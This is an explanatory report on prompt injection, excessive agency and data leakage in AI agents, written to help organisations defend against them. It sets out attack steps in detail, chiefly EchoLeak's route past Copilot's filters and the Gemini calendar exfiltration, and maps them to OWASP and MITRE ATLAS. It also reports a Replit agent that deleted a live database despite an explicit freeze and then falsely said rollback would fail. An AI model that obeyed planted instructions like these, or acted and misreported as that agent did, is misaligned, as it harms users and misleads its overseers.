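# Prompt injection, excessive agency and data leakage in organisations that deploy AI agents

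## What a tool-using agent is and how the three hazards arise

Prompt injection, excessive agency and data leakage are three security hazards for an organisation that uses an AI agent on its own data. Prompt injection is text that makes an AI system behave in ways its developer or user did not intend. Excessive agency means the agent has more functions, permissions or freedom to act than its task needs. Data leakage is the disclosure of confidential data to someone with no right to it. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security, puts these three at the top of its 2026 list of risks for applications built on language models, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

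### The agent loop

A language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. On its own, it cannot open a mailbox or send a message. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to software that carries out actions in response to some of the text it produces. The functions this software can run are the agent's tools. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes how the software calls the model repeatedly, with the output of earlier calls shaping later ones.

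A firm might give its staff a mail assistant that can read the employee's mailbox, search the firm's documents, fetch web pages and send mail. The assistant reaches the mailbox and the document store through connectors, which are standing links that hold the necessary login. An employee might ask it to check whether a supplier has confirmed a delivery date and, if so, to tell the warehouse.

1. The software assembles a text. At the top stand the developer's instructions and a description of each tool.
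2. It adds the employee's request underneath.
3. It passes the whole text to the model, which continues it. The continuation here will probably be a tool call, a short structured line that names the mailbox search and gives the supplier's name as the search term.
4. The software recognises the call, runs the search with the stored login and pastes the messages it finds into the text.
5. The model receives the longer text and continues it again, this time perhaps with a call that sends mail to the warehouse, address and wording included. The software runs that call too.
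6. The loop ends when the model produces an ordinary answer for the employee and no further call.

The model's context is all the input it has at a given moment. Unless the developer has built in a check, the model's output alone determines which tool runs next and with what arguments. At step 4, text that nobody at the firm wrote is added to the context.

### Why planted text can work as an order

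Most software keeps commands and data apart. A database that receives a properly formed query treats a customer's name as a name, whatever characters it contains. A language model has no such division. It only predicts the next token from the text so far, as David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explained in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The developer's instructions, the employee's request and the supplier's email have very different standing in the firm, but the model receives them as parts of one sequence.

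Developers label the parts of the text a model reads. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the usual scheme, in which tags separate the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the model's own output and the results of tools. The tags also rank these sources by authority, and the model is supposed to treat tool results as information rather than instructions.

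The problem, on their evidence, is that models infer a passage's role largely from its style. They trained classifiers on a model's internal activity while it processed identical text inside different tags, so that only the tag could account for any difference. When they applied the classifiers to injected text, the classifiers assigned it to the role whose style it imitated, not the role given by its tag. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the classifiers detected the least role confusion and 70% of the time where they detected the most. For ordinary injections this is a correlation, and it does not mean that tags have no effect. But reliance on style would explain why an agent can treat a sentence on a web page as a user's request if it is phrased like one.

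### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

The problem became widely known in September 2022, when Riley Goodside asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's language model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore the directions and print a taunt, and GPT-3 printed the taunt. It did so again when Goodside's prompt warned of such tricks in advance. A day later, the software developer Simon Willison named the flaw "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022).

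Willison modelled the name "prompt injection" on SQL injection, an attack in which someone types a fragment of database code into a web form and the site pastes it into a query. Programmers could already prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input to the database separately. Willison hoped for a similar interface to language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data. One GPT-3 model already had two slots, but instructions placed in the data slot still took effect. By April 2023 he had added a note calling the idea extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

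Goodside wrote to the model himself, which security researchers call direct prompt injection. Within days of Willison's post, other people used it on a recruitment startup's Twitter bot and got the bot to threaten to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work.

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) studied attacks by someone other than the user. They planted instructions in material that an application was likely to retrieve, and called this indirect prompt injection. Their targets included Microsoft's Bing Chat and test applications they built on GPT-4. Bing Chat's browser sidebar could read the page the user had open, and instructions on that page worked even when the user could not see them. The attacker needed no account and no contact with the user, and could plant the instructions in a web page that ranks well in a search engine, an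 email, or a snippet of text that the user copies and pastes. A short planted instruction could also make the model fetch longer instructions from elsewhere.

In the same paper, Greshake and colleagues forecast that attacks might be possible on personal mail assistants that read emails containing instructions, look up personal data and send mail accordingly. They also foresaw a worm, an injected message that makes each assistant forward it to the next mailbox. Indirect injection requires little technical skill, though. In David C's example, a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the applicant for interview. The model follows the instruction, although it was only supposed to score the CV.

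Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to break its vendor's content rules. Many developers confuse the two, and those who do tend to ignore prompt injection because a model that gives out a napalm recipe embarrasses the vendor, not them. Ye and colleagues, however, count a jailbreak as prompt injection when the user's message imitates a more privileged role, such as the developer's. For a deploying organisation, it matters more who is attacking whom. In jailbreaking the user attacks the vendor's policy, whereas in indirect injection a third party attacks the user and the user's employer.

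### Excessive agency and data leakage

An injected instruction can do only what the agent's tools and logins allow. When they allow too much, the agent has excessive agency. OWASP defines this as the weakness that lets a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output lead to damage, whatever caused the output. The cause may be an injection, but it may also be a badly worded request or a model that makes something up, so an agent can do harm without an attacker.

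OWASP attributes excessive agency to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy, and the mail assistant can easily have all three. Its functionality is excessive because the firm wanted document search, but the connector it installed can also modify and delete files. Its permissions are excessive because the connector logs in through an account that can open every employee's files, although the assistant serves one employee at a time. Its autonomy is excessive if it deletes files or sends messages without anyone's confirmation.

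A function is an action the tool offers to the model, and a permission is an action the connected system will accept from the tool's login. Restricting either one is enough to block an action. OWASP's own scenario also involves a mail assistant. The assistant is meant to summarise incoming mail, but its plugin can send mail too, and a malicious message makes it search the inbox for sensitive information and forward what it finds. A plugin with no send function would have stopped the attack. A read-only login would also have stopped it, even with the send function in place, because the mail server would have refused the request. The third fix leaves functions and permissions unchanged and requires the user to review each draft and press "send".

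Unlike prompt injection and excessive agency, data leakage is an outcome, and it can occur outside the agent's final answer. Respan (2026), a company that sells tests for AI agents, summarises OWASP's current entry as covering any unauthorised channel, including logs and the arguments of tool calls. By that standard, the mail assistant leaks data if it puts a client's name and the terms of an unsigned deal into a search on an outside website, even if the employee only wanted background reading. Many leaks happen without anyone tricking the agent. The training firm HackerDNA notes in *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* that a search tool pointed at an over-shared drive is working as designed when it returns a document that should never have been there.

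### The confused deputy

When an outsider steers the mail assistant, the assistant becomes what computer security has long called a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The stranger who writes to the employee has no login to the firm's document store, but the assistant does. When the stranger's text leads the model to produce a document search, the store receives a valid request from an authorised account and answers it, so the stranger does not need to break a password or get past a firewall.

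Injection is therefore a problem for the deploying organisation as well as for the vendor that trained the model. The organisation chose the connectors and issued the logins, and the agent acts in its name. David C advises designers to measure the risk by imagining the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. If an assistant has no tools, the attacker can at worst make it display misleading text. Through the firm's mail assistant, the attacker could do roughly what a dishonest employee could do with the same access, or with every employee's access if the connector uses an account that opens everyone's files. He adds that conventional confused-deputy vulnerabilities can be fixed, but he doubts that injection will ever be fixed completely.

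### The lethal trifecta

An agent is vulnerable to data theft when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Willison called this combination the lethal trifecta, and a non-specialist can check for it. The mail assistant has all three before anyone connects the document store or the web. The mailbox is full of private data, and it also contains untrusted content, since anyone who knows the address can write to it. The assistant can communicate with the outside by sending mail.

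In one possible attack on the firm, a stranger sends the employee an email that looks like a delivery notice but includes, lower down, instructions for the assistant to find the current price list and email it to an outside address. The next morning, the employee asks for a summary of new mail, and the mailbox tool adds the notice to the context, including the instructions. The model then outputs a document search, a call to the send function and a summary for the employee. The attack may not work, since models' output varies and many such attempts fail, but the attacker can send another email. Willison has collected dozens of reports of such attacks on commercial products, including the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

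Suppose the firm removes the outbound channel, which Willison says is how vendors have usually repaired their products. This takes more than switching off the send function. When the agent fetches a web page, an image loads automatically or the employee clicks a link, the requested address can contain a line copied from a contract. Once the firm has closed all of these routes, the price list can no longer reach the stranger. But the planted lines can still get into the context and lead to a call that deletes the price list. They can also corrupt the summary, for instance by inserting a claim that the supplier has new bank details. Data can still leak inside the firm too, where the over-privileged connector may show an employee a colleague's salary.

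If the firm cuts off untrusted content instead, outsiders can no longer plant instructions for the assistant. This is a drastic step for a mail assistant, because it can no longer read mail from outside. The firm would also have to deal with outsiders' text in the document store, such as a contract drafted by a supplier. Even then, the assistant can still make mistakes. It may send the price list to the wrong one of two customers with similar names, or delete the folder that holds the final versions when asked to tidy up old drafts.

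The last possibility is to remove the private data, leaving the assistant with only its own empty mailbox and documents the firm has already published, so there is nothing worth stealing. An injected instruction could still make the assistant send fraudulent mail from the firm's address or delete the documents. Even though the documents are public, deleting them would harm the firm if it had no other copies.

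HackerDNA reports that OWASP's 2026 edition recommends the trifecta as a check before deployment, and adds that removing any one element closes the high-impact path of attack. This is true of theft by an outsider but overstates the protection against other harms. Deletion requires only a tool that can delete and a model output that calls it, whether that output results from a planted instruction or an ordinary mistake. The limits on agency that OWASP describes protect against this. The firm in the example wanted to search its documents, so a search-only connector would have been enough.

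## Documented cases in which agents leaked or destroyed data

The firm's mail assistant is fictional, but Microsoft 365 Copilot is a real product with much the same reading access, and in early 2025 a stranger's email could make it leak the data of the employee using it. Researchers found the flaw, which they named EchoLeak, before any criminal is known to have done so. Another research team later used a calendar invitation to extract details of private meetings from Google's Gemini. The other two cases involve coding agents. Amazon shipped an attacker's instructions inside its coding assistant, and an agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database with no attacker involved.

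### EchoLeak

Copilot works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches what that employee can open, including the mailbox, OneDrive and SharePoint files and Teams chats, and adds the most relevant passages to the model's context. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024, according to Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025). Copilot could only display an answer on the employee's screen and could not send email, so most of the attack consists of getting the data from Copilot to the attacker.

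Aim Security, a start-up that sells protection for AI systems, spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot, as Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*. Its researchers had a working attack by January 2025. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the team's own account.

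The attack starts with an email to an employee, which can come from any address. Microsoft screened incoming text with a classifier, a separate model meant to detect injected instructions before they reached Copilot. The classifier let Aim's email through because the email never mentioned Copilot or AI and addressed its instructions to the employee, as an ordinary work email would. Ravia expects such classifiers to be generally unreliable, because an injection can be written on any topic and in any tone or language, and developers have few good collections of real examples to train them on.

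Next, Copilot's search had to retrieve the email. Many such systems convert each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then fetch the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question. A short email would match only a few questions, so Aim wrote a very long one that the system would split into pieces. It repeated the instructions throughout the email, each time under a heading about a common workplace subject, such as onboarding or leave. The researchers did not know exactly how Copilot's search worked, but in their tests Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics.

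Once the instructions were in the model's context alongside internal documents, they directed the model to pick out the most sensitive item there and write it into a web address on the attacker's server, so that any request for the address would send the item to the attacker.

Copilot normally deleted links to outside websites from its answers. But Markdown, the notation Copilot uses for formatting, allows a link's address to be on a separate line from its text, and Microsoft's filter missed links in that form. The employee would then see a link and might click it. Aim wanted an attack that needed no click, so it had the model produce an image in the same notation, since browsers load images automatically. This failed at first because the attacker's server was not on the content security policy of Copilot's page, a list of the sites from which the browser may load images.

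The listed sites belonged almost entirely to Microsoft, so the researchers looked for a Microsoft service that would fetch an outside address on request. They found one in SharePoint, but it worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found one in Teams, which retrieves images for link previews and needed no invitation. The browser requested an image from Teams, Teams requested the attacker's address, and the secret appeared in the attacker's server log. The email also contained an instruction telling its reader never to mention the email, supposedly for compliance reasons, so Copilot left it out of the sources for its answer.

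Aim called this a "zero-click" attack. The employee did not have to open the email or click anything, but did have to use Copilot. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, the leak in Aim's video starts when the victim asks Copilot about a subject that the email mentions. Aim's chief technology officer, Adir Gruss, gave Goldman a slightly different account, in which Copilot scans mail in the background. Ravia's more technical account supports SC Media's version. According to Ravia, an attacker could take only what the context held at that moment: the chat so far, the documents Copilot had fetched, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation.

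Microsoft entered the flaw in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. It rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (GCVE, 2025). Both found that an attacker needed no account and no action by the user, and that the threat to confidentiality was high. Microsoft's score is higher because Microsoft also counted effects beyond the vulnerable component and a small risk to data integrity.

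The repair took about five months. Microsoft tried a first fix in April 2025, found further problems in May and then corrected the service on its own servers. Aim published its findings on 11 June. Gruss told Goldman that this was very slow, partly because the problem was new and Aim had to wait while the right teams at Microsoft learned about it. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft, among other changes, stripped the overlooked link style and embedded images from incoming outside content. They add that Microsoft reportedly introduced an option to keep outside messages out of Copilot's answers in certain contexts.

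Researchers demonstrated EchoLeak on a live commercial product. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers, and on 14 June the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation. Outsiders can do little to check this because Microsoft runs the service. The case is still a concern for organisations that deploy AI agents, because Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack. Customers could have stopped using Copilot, but only Microsoft could repair the flaw.

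ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, did not need the employee's browser. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts how researchers sent a crafted email to a Gmail account that a user had connected to the agent. Hidden instructions in the email led the agent to find sensitive mail and leak it by visiting a web address. The agent made this request from the vendor's servers, so a firm monitoring its own computers might see nothing. The researchers reported that the attack succeeded every time in repeated tests. Copilot has also had at least one more flaw of this general type, CVE-2026-42824, which Microsoft catalogued as a command injection that could disclose information over a network. Microsoft said it had already fully mitigated the problem.

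### The Gemini calendar flaw

Gemini can answer questions about a user's day because it reads the titles, times, attendees and descriptions of events in Google Calendar. It can also create events. Anyone who sends the user an invitation writes its description, and Miggo Security, an application-security firm, planted instructions for Gemini there. The firm published the flaw in January 2026, days after another firm, Varonis, described Reprompt, a one-click attack on the consumer version of Copilot.

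The planted event did nothing until the user asked an everyday question, such as whether Saturday was free. Gemini then loaded the relevant events, including Miggo's. Following the instructions in the description of Miggo's event, it summarised the user's meetings on a particular day, including private ones, then created a new event and wrote the summary into its description. The user saw only a reply that the time slot was free. According to Liad Eliyahu, Miggo's head of research, quoted in Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026), the attacker could see the new event and read the summary in many companies' calendar configurations. Stricter sharing settings would presumably have prevented this.

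Copilot's link filter and image policy would not have helped here, because the data never travelled in a web address. It moved from one calendar entry to another inside a Google service, through a function that Gemini was supposed to have. The Hacker News quotes the security firm Praetorian making the point more generally: if a model can write to a field, log, database entry or file, data can leak through it. A firm listing its agent's outbound channels would probably think of email and web requests first and could easily miss the shared calendar.

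Google lists several defences for Gemini, including classifiers for injected instructions, the removal of suspicious links and a framework for asking users to confirm actions. Miggo's instructions were difficult for the classifiers to detect because they resembled ordinary requests to summarise meetings and add events. Eliyahu describes them as something a user might plausibly ask. The request was harmful only because of who had written it and who could read the result. Miggo says the new event appeared without the user taking any action, so it seems that creating it required no confirmation at the time.

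SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* reports that Google confirmed the vulnerability and fixed it. Like EchoLeak, the attack was a demonstration. The press accounts of how it worked are all based on Miggo's report, and none names a victim.

### The Amazon Q compromise

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant that programmers can install as an extension to the editor Visual Studio Code. A companion tool runs in the terminal, where programmers type commands, and can act as an agent on the programmer's machine. Such an agent can potentially delete the programmer's files and, if the programmer has logged in to a cloud account, may be able to delete resources there too.

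In July 2025 an attacker added code to the public GitHub repository of the Amazon Q extension for VS Code. The code started the terminal agent with a prompt to generate commands that would wipe the machine and the cloud resources, according to JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025). Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* dates the change to 13 July and its release, in version 1.84.0, to 17 July. Security researchers raised the alarm on 23 July.

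Programmers received the planted instructions from Amazon, in an official release of software they had chosen to trust, rather than through a web page or an email that the agent read. Keeping coding agents away from strangers' documents would not have protected a firm from this.

How the attacker got in remains partly in dispute. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), a bulletin from Amazon's cloud division, attributes the breach to a GitHub token (a stored credential) in AWS's automated build system that had broader permissions than it should have had. The token let the attacker commit code, which the build system then included in a release. The attacker instead told the news site 404 Media that Amazon granted them administrative permissions after they submitted a pull request (a proposed change to the code) from a newly created account. CyberInsider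 reports that a search of GitHub's event logs found no trace of that request. According to BeyondMachines, the attacker wanted to expose what they called Amazon's "AI security theater".

No user is known to have lost data. By AWS's account, the malicious code could not run because it contained a syntax error, so the attacker's mistake prevented the damage rather than any safeguard. AWS's first bulletin, of 23 July, described only an "attempted" code modification and said that the issue had not affected end users. Two days later, AWS revised the bulletin to state plainly that the malicious code had gone out with the extension.

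Amazon revoked the credentials, removed the code, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released 1.85.0. These steps closed the route into the product but did not change what a coding agent could do once it had bad instructions, which later bulletins address. In October 2025, AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) acknowledged prompt injection flaws involving commands the assistant could run without a person's confirmation. In June 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) described a flaw that let a malicious project's configuration files run commands automatically after a programmer opened and trusted the project.

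### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was using Replit, a platform where people build software by describing what they want to an agent. The agent deleted the live production database, which held the company's real records, during a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the software. Lemkin had declared the freeze and explicitly told the agent not to make changes.

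None of the accounts mentions planted text or an outside attacker. The agent could delete the records because its development work also gave it access to the production database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged this and said it "should never be possible". The freeze existed only as an instruction to the agent, and nothing in the database enforced it.

After the deletion, the agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier state of the system, would not work. Lemkin recovered the data anyway, according to Fortune (2025), and LatestLY reproduces the post in which he wrote that the rollback had worked. A customer who believed the agent might have given up on data that could be recovered. Replit's documentation described rollbacks that include database changes, as The Stack noted, although the passage concerned the development environment.

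According to Tom's Hardware, the agent also generated explanations for what it had done, including that it had "panicked instead of thinking", and scored the disaster 95 out of 100. These explanations are poor evidence of the cause, because a language model asked for a reason will produce a plausible one, and this model had just been wrong about the rollback.

Some accounts of the incident overstate the loss. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to permanent data loss, which Lemkin's own post contradicts. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* describes Lemkin as unable to roll back the changes, yet also reports Masad's statement that Replit had backups. The deletion still caused harm, because a company temporarily lost its live records and its founder had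 to find out for himself that he could recover them. The OECD entry also mentions data that the agent fabricated.

Masad promised Lemkin a refund. Replit began to separate development and production databases automatically, improved its rollback systems and started work on a planning-only mode, in which a user can discuss changes with the agent but the agent cannot make them. In this mode, the software itself would enforce a freeze.

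### Which hazards mattered, and what would have stopped each case

| Case | Prompt injection | Excessive agency | Data leakage | One restriction that would probably have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Necessary | Debatable | The result | No outside links or images in Copilot's answers |
| Gemini calendar flaw | Necessary | Necessary: Gemini could create an event unasked | The result | User approval for every new event |
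| Amazon Q | Necessary to the attacker's method | Necessary, first of all in the build system | None | A build token that could not change the source code |
| Replit | None | Necessary and sufficient | None | No write access to the production database |

Whether EchoLeak involved excessive agency is debatable, because Copilot's access roughly matched its job. It could read what the employee could read, and it had no send function to abuse. Reddy and Gujral classify one step of the attack as excessive agency: Copilot retrieved an outsider's email to answer a question about internal matters. By that standard, most assistants that search mail and company documents together have too much agency. That may be correct, but reducing their agency would remove part of what firms buy them for.

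Reddy and Gujral also expect that a strict image policy, a list of permitted addresses or human review of outside content would each have stopped EchoLeak's automatic leak, but that labels marking outside text as untrusted would not. They did not reproduce the attack, so these predictions are untested, and they contradict themselves on one point. In a table, they predict that the leak would still occur if Copilot used only internal sources by default, but in the text they write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses unknown senders' emails to answer questions about internal projects. The text is more convincing, since the model would never receive the planted instructions.

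The image policy also needs care. Microsoft already had one, but it failed because a service on the permitted list would fetch addresses that were not on the list. Blocking only automatic images would still have allowed the earlier version of the attack, in which the employee clicks a link, so the table's restriction covers both automatic images and links.

An approval step should have worked for Gemini, because the user had only asked a question and a request to approve a new event full of meeting notes would have looked odd to anyone who read it. Many people would not read it, so a firm that expects this of its users could instead stop Gemini from writing to the calendar while it answers a question.

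In the Amazon case, the most effective restriction was outside the agent. An approval step in the agent might not have helped, since code that can start an agent can perhaps also start it with approvals switched off. The attacker may not even have needed the agent, because malicious code in an extension can often delete files directly. The agent let the attacker describe the destruction in plain English and leave a model to work out the commands for each machine. The customers' remaining protection was to limit what any program on a programmer's machine could delete, and to keep backups that could not be accessed with that machine's logins.

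Willison (2025), in a note on *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, saw the Copilot flaw as another instance of the lethal trifecta, and the Gemini flaw fits that description too. The Replit deletion does not, because a perfect filter for planted instructions and a complete block on outbound traffic would not have made Lemkin's database any harder to delete.

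## What OWASP, MITRE ATLAS and the joint guidance on AI data security say

Firms that deploy AI agents can consult three free public security references. OWASP ranks the main risks in applications built on language models to help developers and security teams decide what to work on first. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the techniques attackers use against AI systems. In May 2025, six security agencies from four countries recommended practices for protecting the data used to train and operate AI systems. Only OWASP's list covers all three hazards of prompt injection, excessive agency and data leakage. ATLAS covers attacks, so it leaves out accidents such as the Replit database deletion, and the agencies' guidance is mostly about training data.

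### OWASP's ranking of risks

OWASP has published three editions of its Top 10 for Large Language Model (LLM) Applications. Prompt injection has ranked first in every edition, and excessive agency and data leakage have moved up the list.

| Hazard | OWASP's name for it | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Data leakage | Sensitive information disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 |
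| Excessive agency | Excessive agency | 8 | 6 | 3 |

SecureLayer7's *OWASP Top 10 LLM And GenAI Security Risks And Preventions* lists excessive agency as a new entry for 2025, but ReversingLabs, another security company, shows it eighth on the 2023 list.

OWASP's ranking rests mainly on a vote among practitioners. For the 2026 edition, OWASP also compared the vote with records of real incidents, and Invicti, which sells security testing, reports that the two did not always agree. Excessive agency's rise from sixth to third therefore shows that practitioners worry about it more than they used to. It cannot show where losses fall, although CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* takes it as the clearest signal that "loss now concentrates in autonomy".

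Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that in the 2026 edition, dated 3 August (OWASP, 2026), a prompt injection can come from a legitimate user as well as an attacker. For example, an employee could paste in a customer's email without noticing the instructions at the bottom. Invicti adds that OWASP widened the entry to include instructions that arrive in another medium, such as an image, instructions that persist in an agent's memory, and the damage an injection can do through an agent's tools.

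OWASP's main advice on injection is to assume that the model will eventually follow planted instructions, and to limit in advance what it may do and where its output may go. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a summary by the software company Superblocks, lists three measures: separating untrusted input from the rest, giving tools the least access they need, and requiring human approval for consequential actions. For the mail assistant, this would mean labelling a supplier's email as outside text, connecting the document store through a read-only login, and showing the employee each message before it goes out. Labelling is probably the weakest of these, since models seem to be influenced more by a passage's style than by its label.

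According to Infosecurity Magazine, sensitive information disclosure typically begins when users enter personal data, financial data or login details, which the system later reveals. An agent can leak data even when users enter nothing sensitive, because it fetches confidential records itself. Superblocks includes retrieved records in its summary of OWASP's entry, and lists filtering output, holding less data and restricting what the model can retrieve as remedies. OWASP arranges its own measures in tiers so that an organisation can adopt them step by step.

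EchoLeak would have been hard to prevent with these remedies because Microsoft already filtered Copilot's output and restricted its retrieval to what the employee could open. Holding less data would have reduced the loss, but an office assistant is not very useful if it has little to search.

OWASP keeps the three causes of excessive agency it gave in 2025, and advises developers to minimise the number of tools, what each tool can do and what each login permits. The 2025 edition gives the example of an agent that uses a shop's database to recommend products. The agent may need to read the products table, but it should not be able to open other tables or to insert, change or delete records. OWASP wants the database to enforce these limits through the permissions of the agent's login, a safeguard that Lemkin's code freeze lacked.

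The 2025 edition also advises that an agent acting for a user should have only that user's authorisation, and only as much of it as the task needs. The firm's mail assistant would then open only the files of the employee who asked. OWASP also suggests limiting how fast a mail assistant can send messages, to reduce the damage if it is hijacked. This would slow down a worm or a bulk theft, but it would not stop the theft of a price list that fits in one email.

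Two entries below the top three mattered in the documented cases. The Amazon Q compromise fits most obviously under supply chain risks, which SC Media lists fourth. Improper output handling, which means passing a model's output to other software without adequate checks, fell from fifth place in 2025 to tenth in 2026. Yet this is how the data got out in EchoLeak, when Copilot's page loaded an image from an address the model had written.

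### The separate list for agents

In December 2025, OWASP published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications, numbered ASI01 to ASI10. Respan reports that OWASP advises people to read it alongside the main list, because many real incidents fall on the boundary between the two. In its announcement of the 2026 edition, OWASP (2026) says it has expanded the cross-references from the main list to the agentic list and ATLAS.

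Half of the agentic list divides up ground that the main list already covers:

- Agent goal hijack (ASI01) is the effect of a successful injection, in which the agent pursues the attacker's task.
- Tool misuse and exploitation (ASI02) and identity and privilege abuse (ASI03) break excessive agency into what an agent does with its tools and whose authority it uses.
- Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities (ASI04) are compromised components, as in the Amazon Q case.
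- Unexpected code execution (ASI05) happens when an agent runs code that nobody meant it to run.

The agentic list adds risks that have more to do with time, and with other agents and people. In memory and context poisoning (ASI06), for example, a planted email could get the mail assistant to store a note that a certain outside address belongs to the firm's accountant. The assistant could then send an invoice there months later, after the employee has deleted the email.

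Insecure inter-agent communication (ASI07) and cascading failures (ASI08) apply when the assistant hands work to other agents, which may trust its output and pass on any errors. Human-agent trust exploitation (ASI09) concerns people who approve something because an agent presented it convincingly. Rogue agents (ASI10) depart from their intended function. Data leakage has no separate entry, presumably because most of the listed risks can lead to it.

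CyberSaint points out that neither list is a compliance framework, so a firm cannot pass or fail either. OWASP has also accepted a donated Agent Control Standard, meant to help organisations enforce limits while an agent is running.

### MITRE's catalogue of attacks

ATLAS stands for Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* notes that MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its widely used catalogue of attacks on conventional computer systems. A tactic in ATLAS is something an attacker wants to achieve at a given stage, such as exfiltration (getting data out). A technique is a way of achieving it, and a sub-technique is a more specific version. Each technique has a number, so a security vendor and its customer can be sure they are discussing the same attack. ATLAS also contains mitigations and case studies.

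Since version 5.0.0, ATLAS has also recorded how much evidence there is for a technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. On the public record, EchoLeak is a demonstration.

That version contained 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies. MITRE dates it to September 2025 in its notes, while Vectra AI gives those totals for October and counts 84 techniques and 42 case studies by November. MITRE then moved to monthly releases. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, say a joint project with companies including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. The project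 finished that phase of its work with the April 2026 updates. Any count of ATLAS entries goes out of date quickly, so a firm that maps its risks onto the catalogue should note which version it used.

Version 5.0.0 also added the first 14 techniques and sub-techniques specific to agents, which MITRE developed with Zenity. Zenity sells security for AI agents, so it has an interest in how people see these threats, but anyone can check the definitions against known cases. The techniques describe most of what an attacker might do to the firm's mail assistant.

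An attacker might start by finding out which documents the assistant searches, which tools it has, and what triggers it, such as an incoming email. MITRE's *Tool Definitions* gives OneDrive and SharePoint as examples of data sources an attacker could discover, and sending email as an example of a way to get data out.

An attacker may also seek lasting influence through AI agent context poisoning (AML.T0080), which manipulates the context that an agent's model works from. Changes to the agent's "memory" carry over into future chats, while changes to a "thread" last for the rest of one conversation, which may run over several sessions. An attacker who can edit an agent's configuration files can affect every agent that shares them.

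An attacker can then search for passwords in internal documents that the firm has made searchable for its agent, perhaps without anyone realising the passwords were there. There may also be passwords in the agent's own configuration. MITRE's *Data from AI Services* (AML.T0085) covers the collection of confidential information more broadly, and notes that agents may have access to tools and data sources that users cannot reach directly. This is the confused deputy problem again, and it is why it matters so much which login the firm chooses for the connector.

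An attacker can use the agent's own tools to get the data out. MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* (AML.T0086) applies to any tool that can write something, such as one that sends emails, edits documents, updates customer records or generates images. The data travels in the tool's input, as part of an action that looks legitimate. The Gemini calendar flaw fits this definition almost exactly. insidejob's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation*, an unofficial copy of the entry, rates the technique as "realized".

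MITRE has continued to add and revise agent techniques. It renamed an older entry on compromised plugins to *AI Agent Tool Invocation* (AML.T0053), which now covers the use of an agent's tools in general, including tools that run code. *Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation* (AML.T0101) describes what the Amazon Q attacker attempted. *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* (AML.T0110) covers attackers who alter a tool the agent already uses, for example by changing its description or adding hidden logic. An attacker could then read the output even if the model behaves well and the firm trusts the tool.

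EchoLeak shows how well the catalogue fits a real chain of steps.

| Step in EchoLeak | Nearest ATLAS technique | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in an email enter Copilot's context and take effect | LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) | Closely |
| Copilot gathers the employee's files and messages | Data from AI Services (AML.T0085) | Partly: the definition assumes an attacker with access to the service, but Aim needed only the employee's email address |
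| The browser loads an image whose address contains the secret | LLM Response Rendering (AML.T0077) | Closely |

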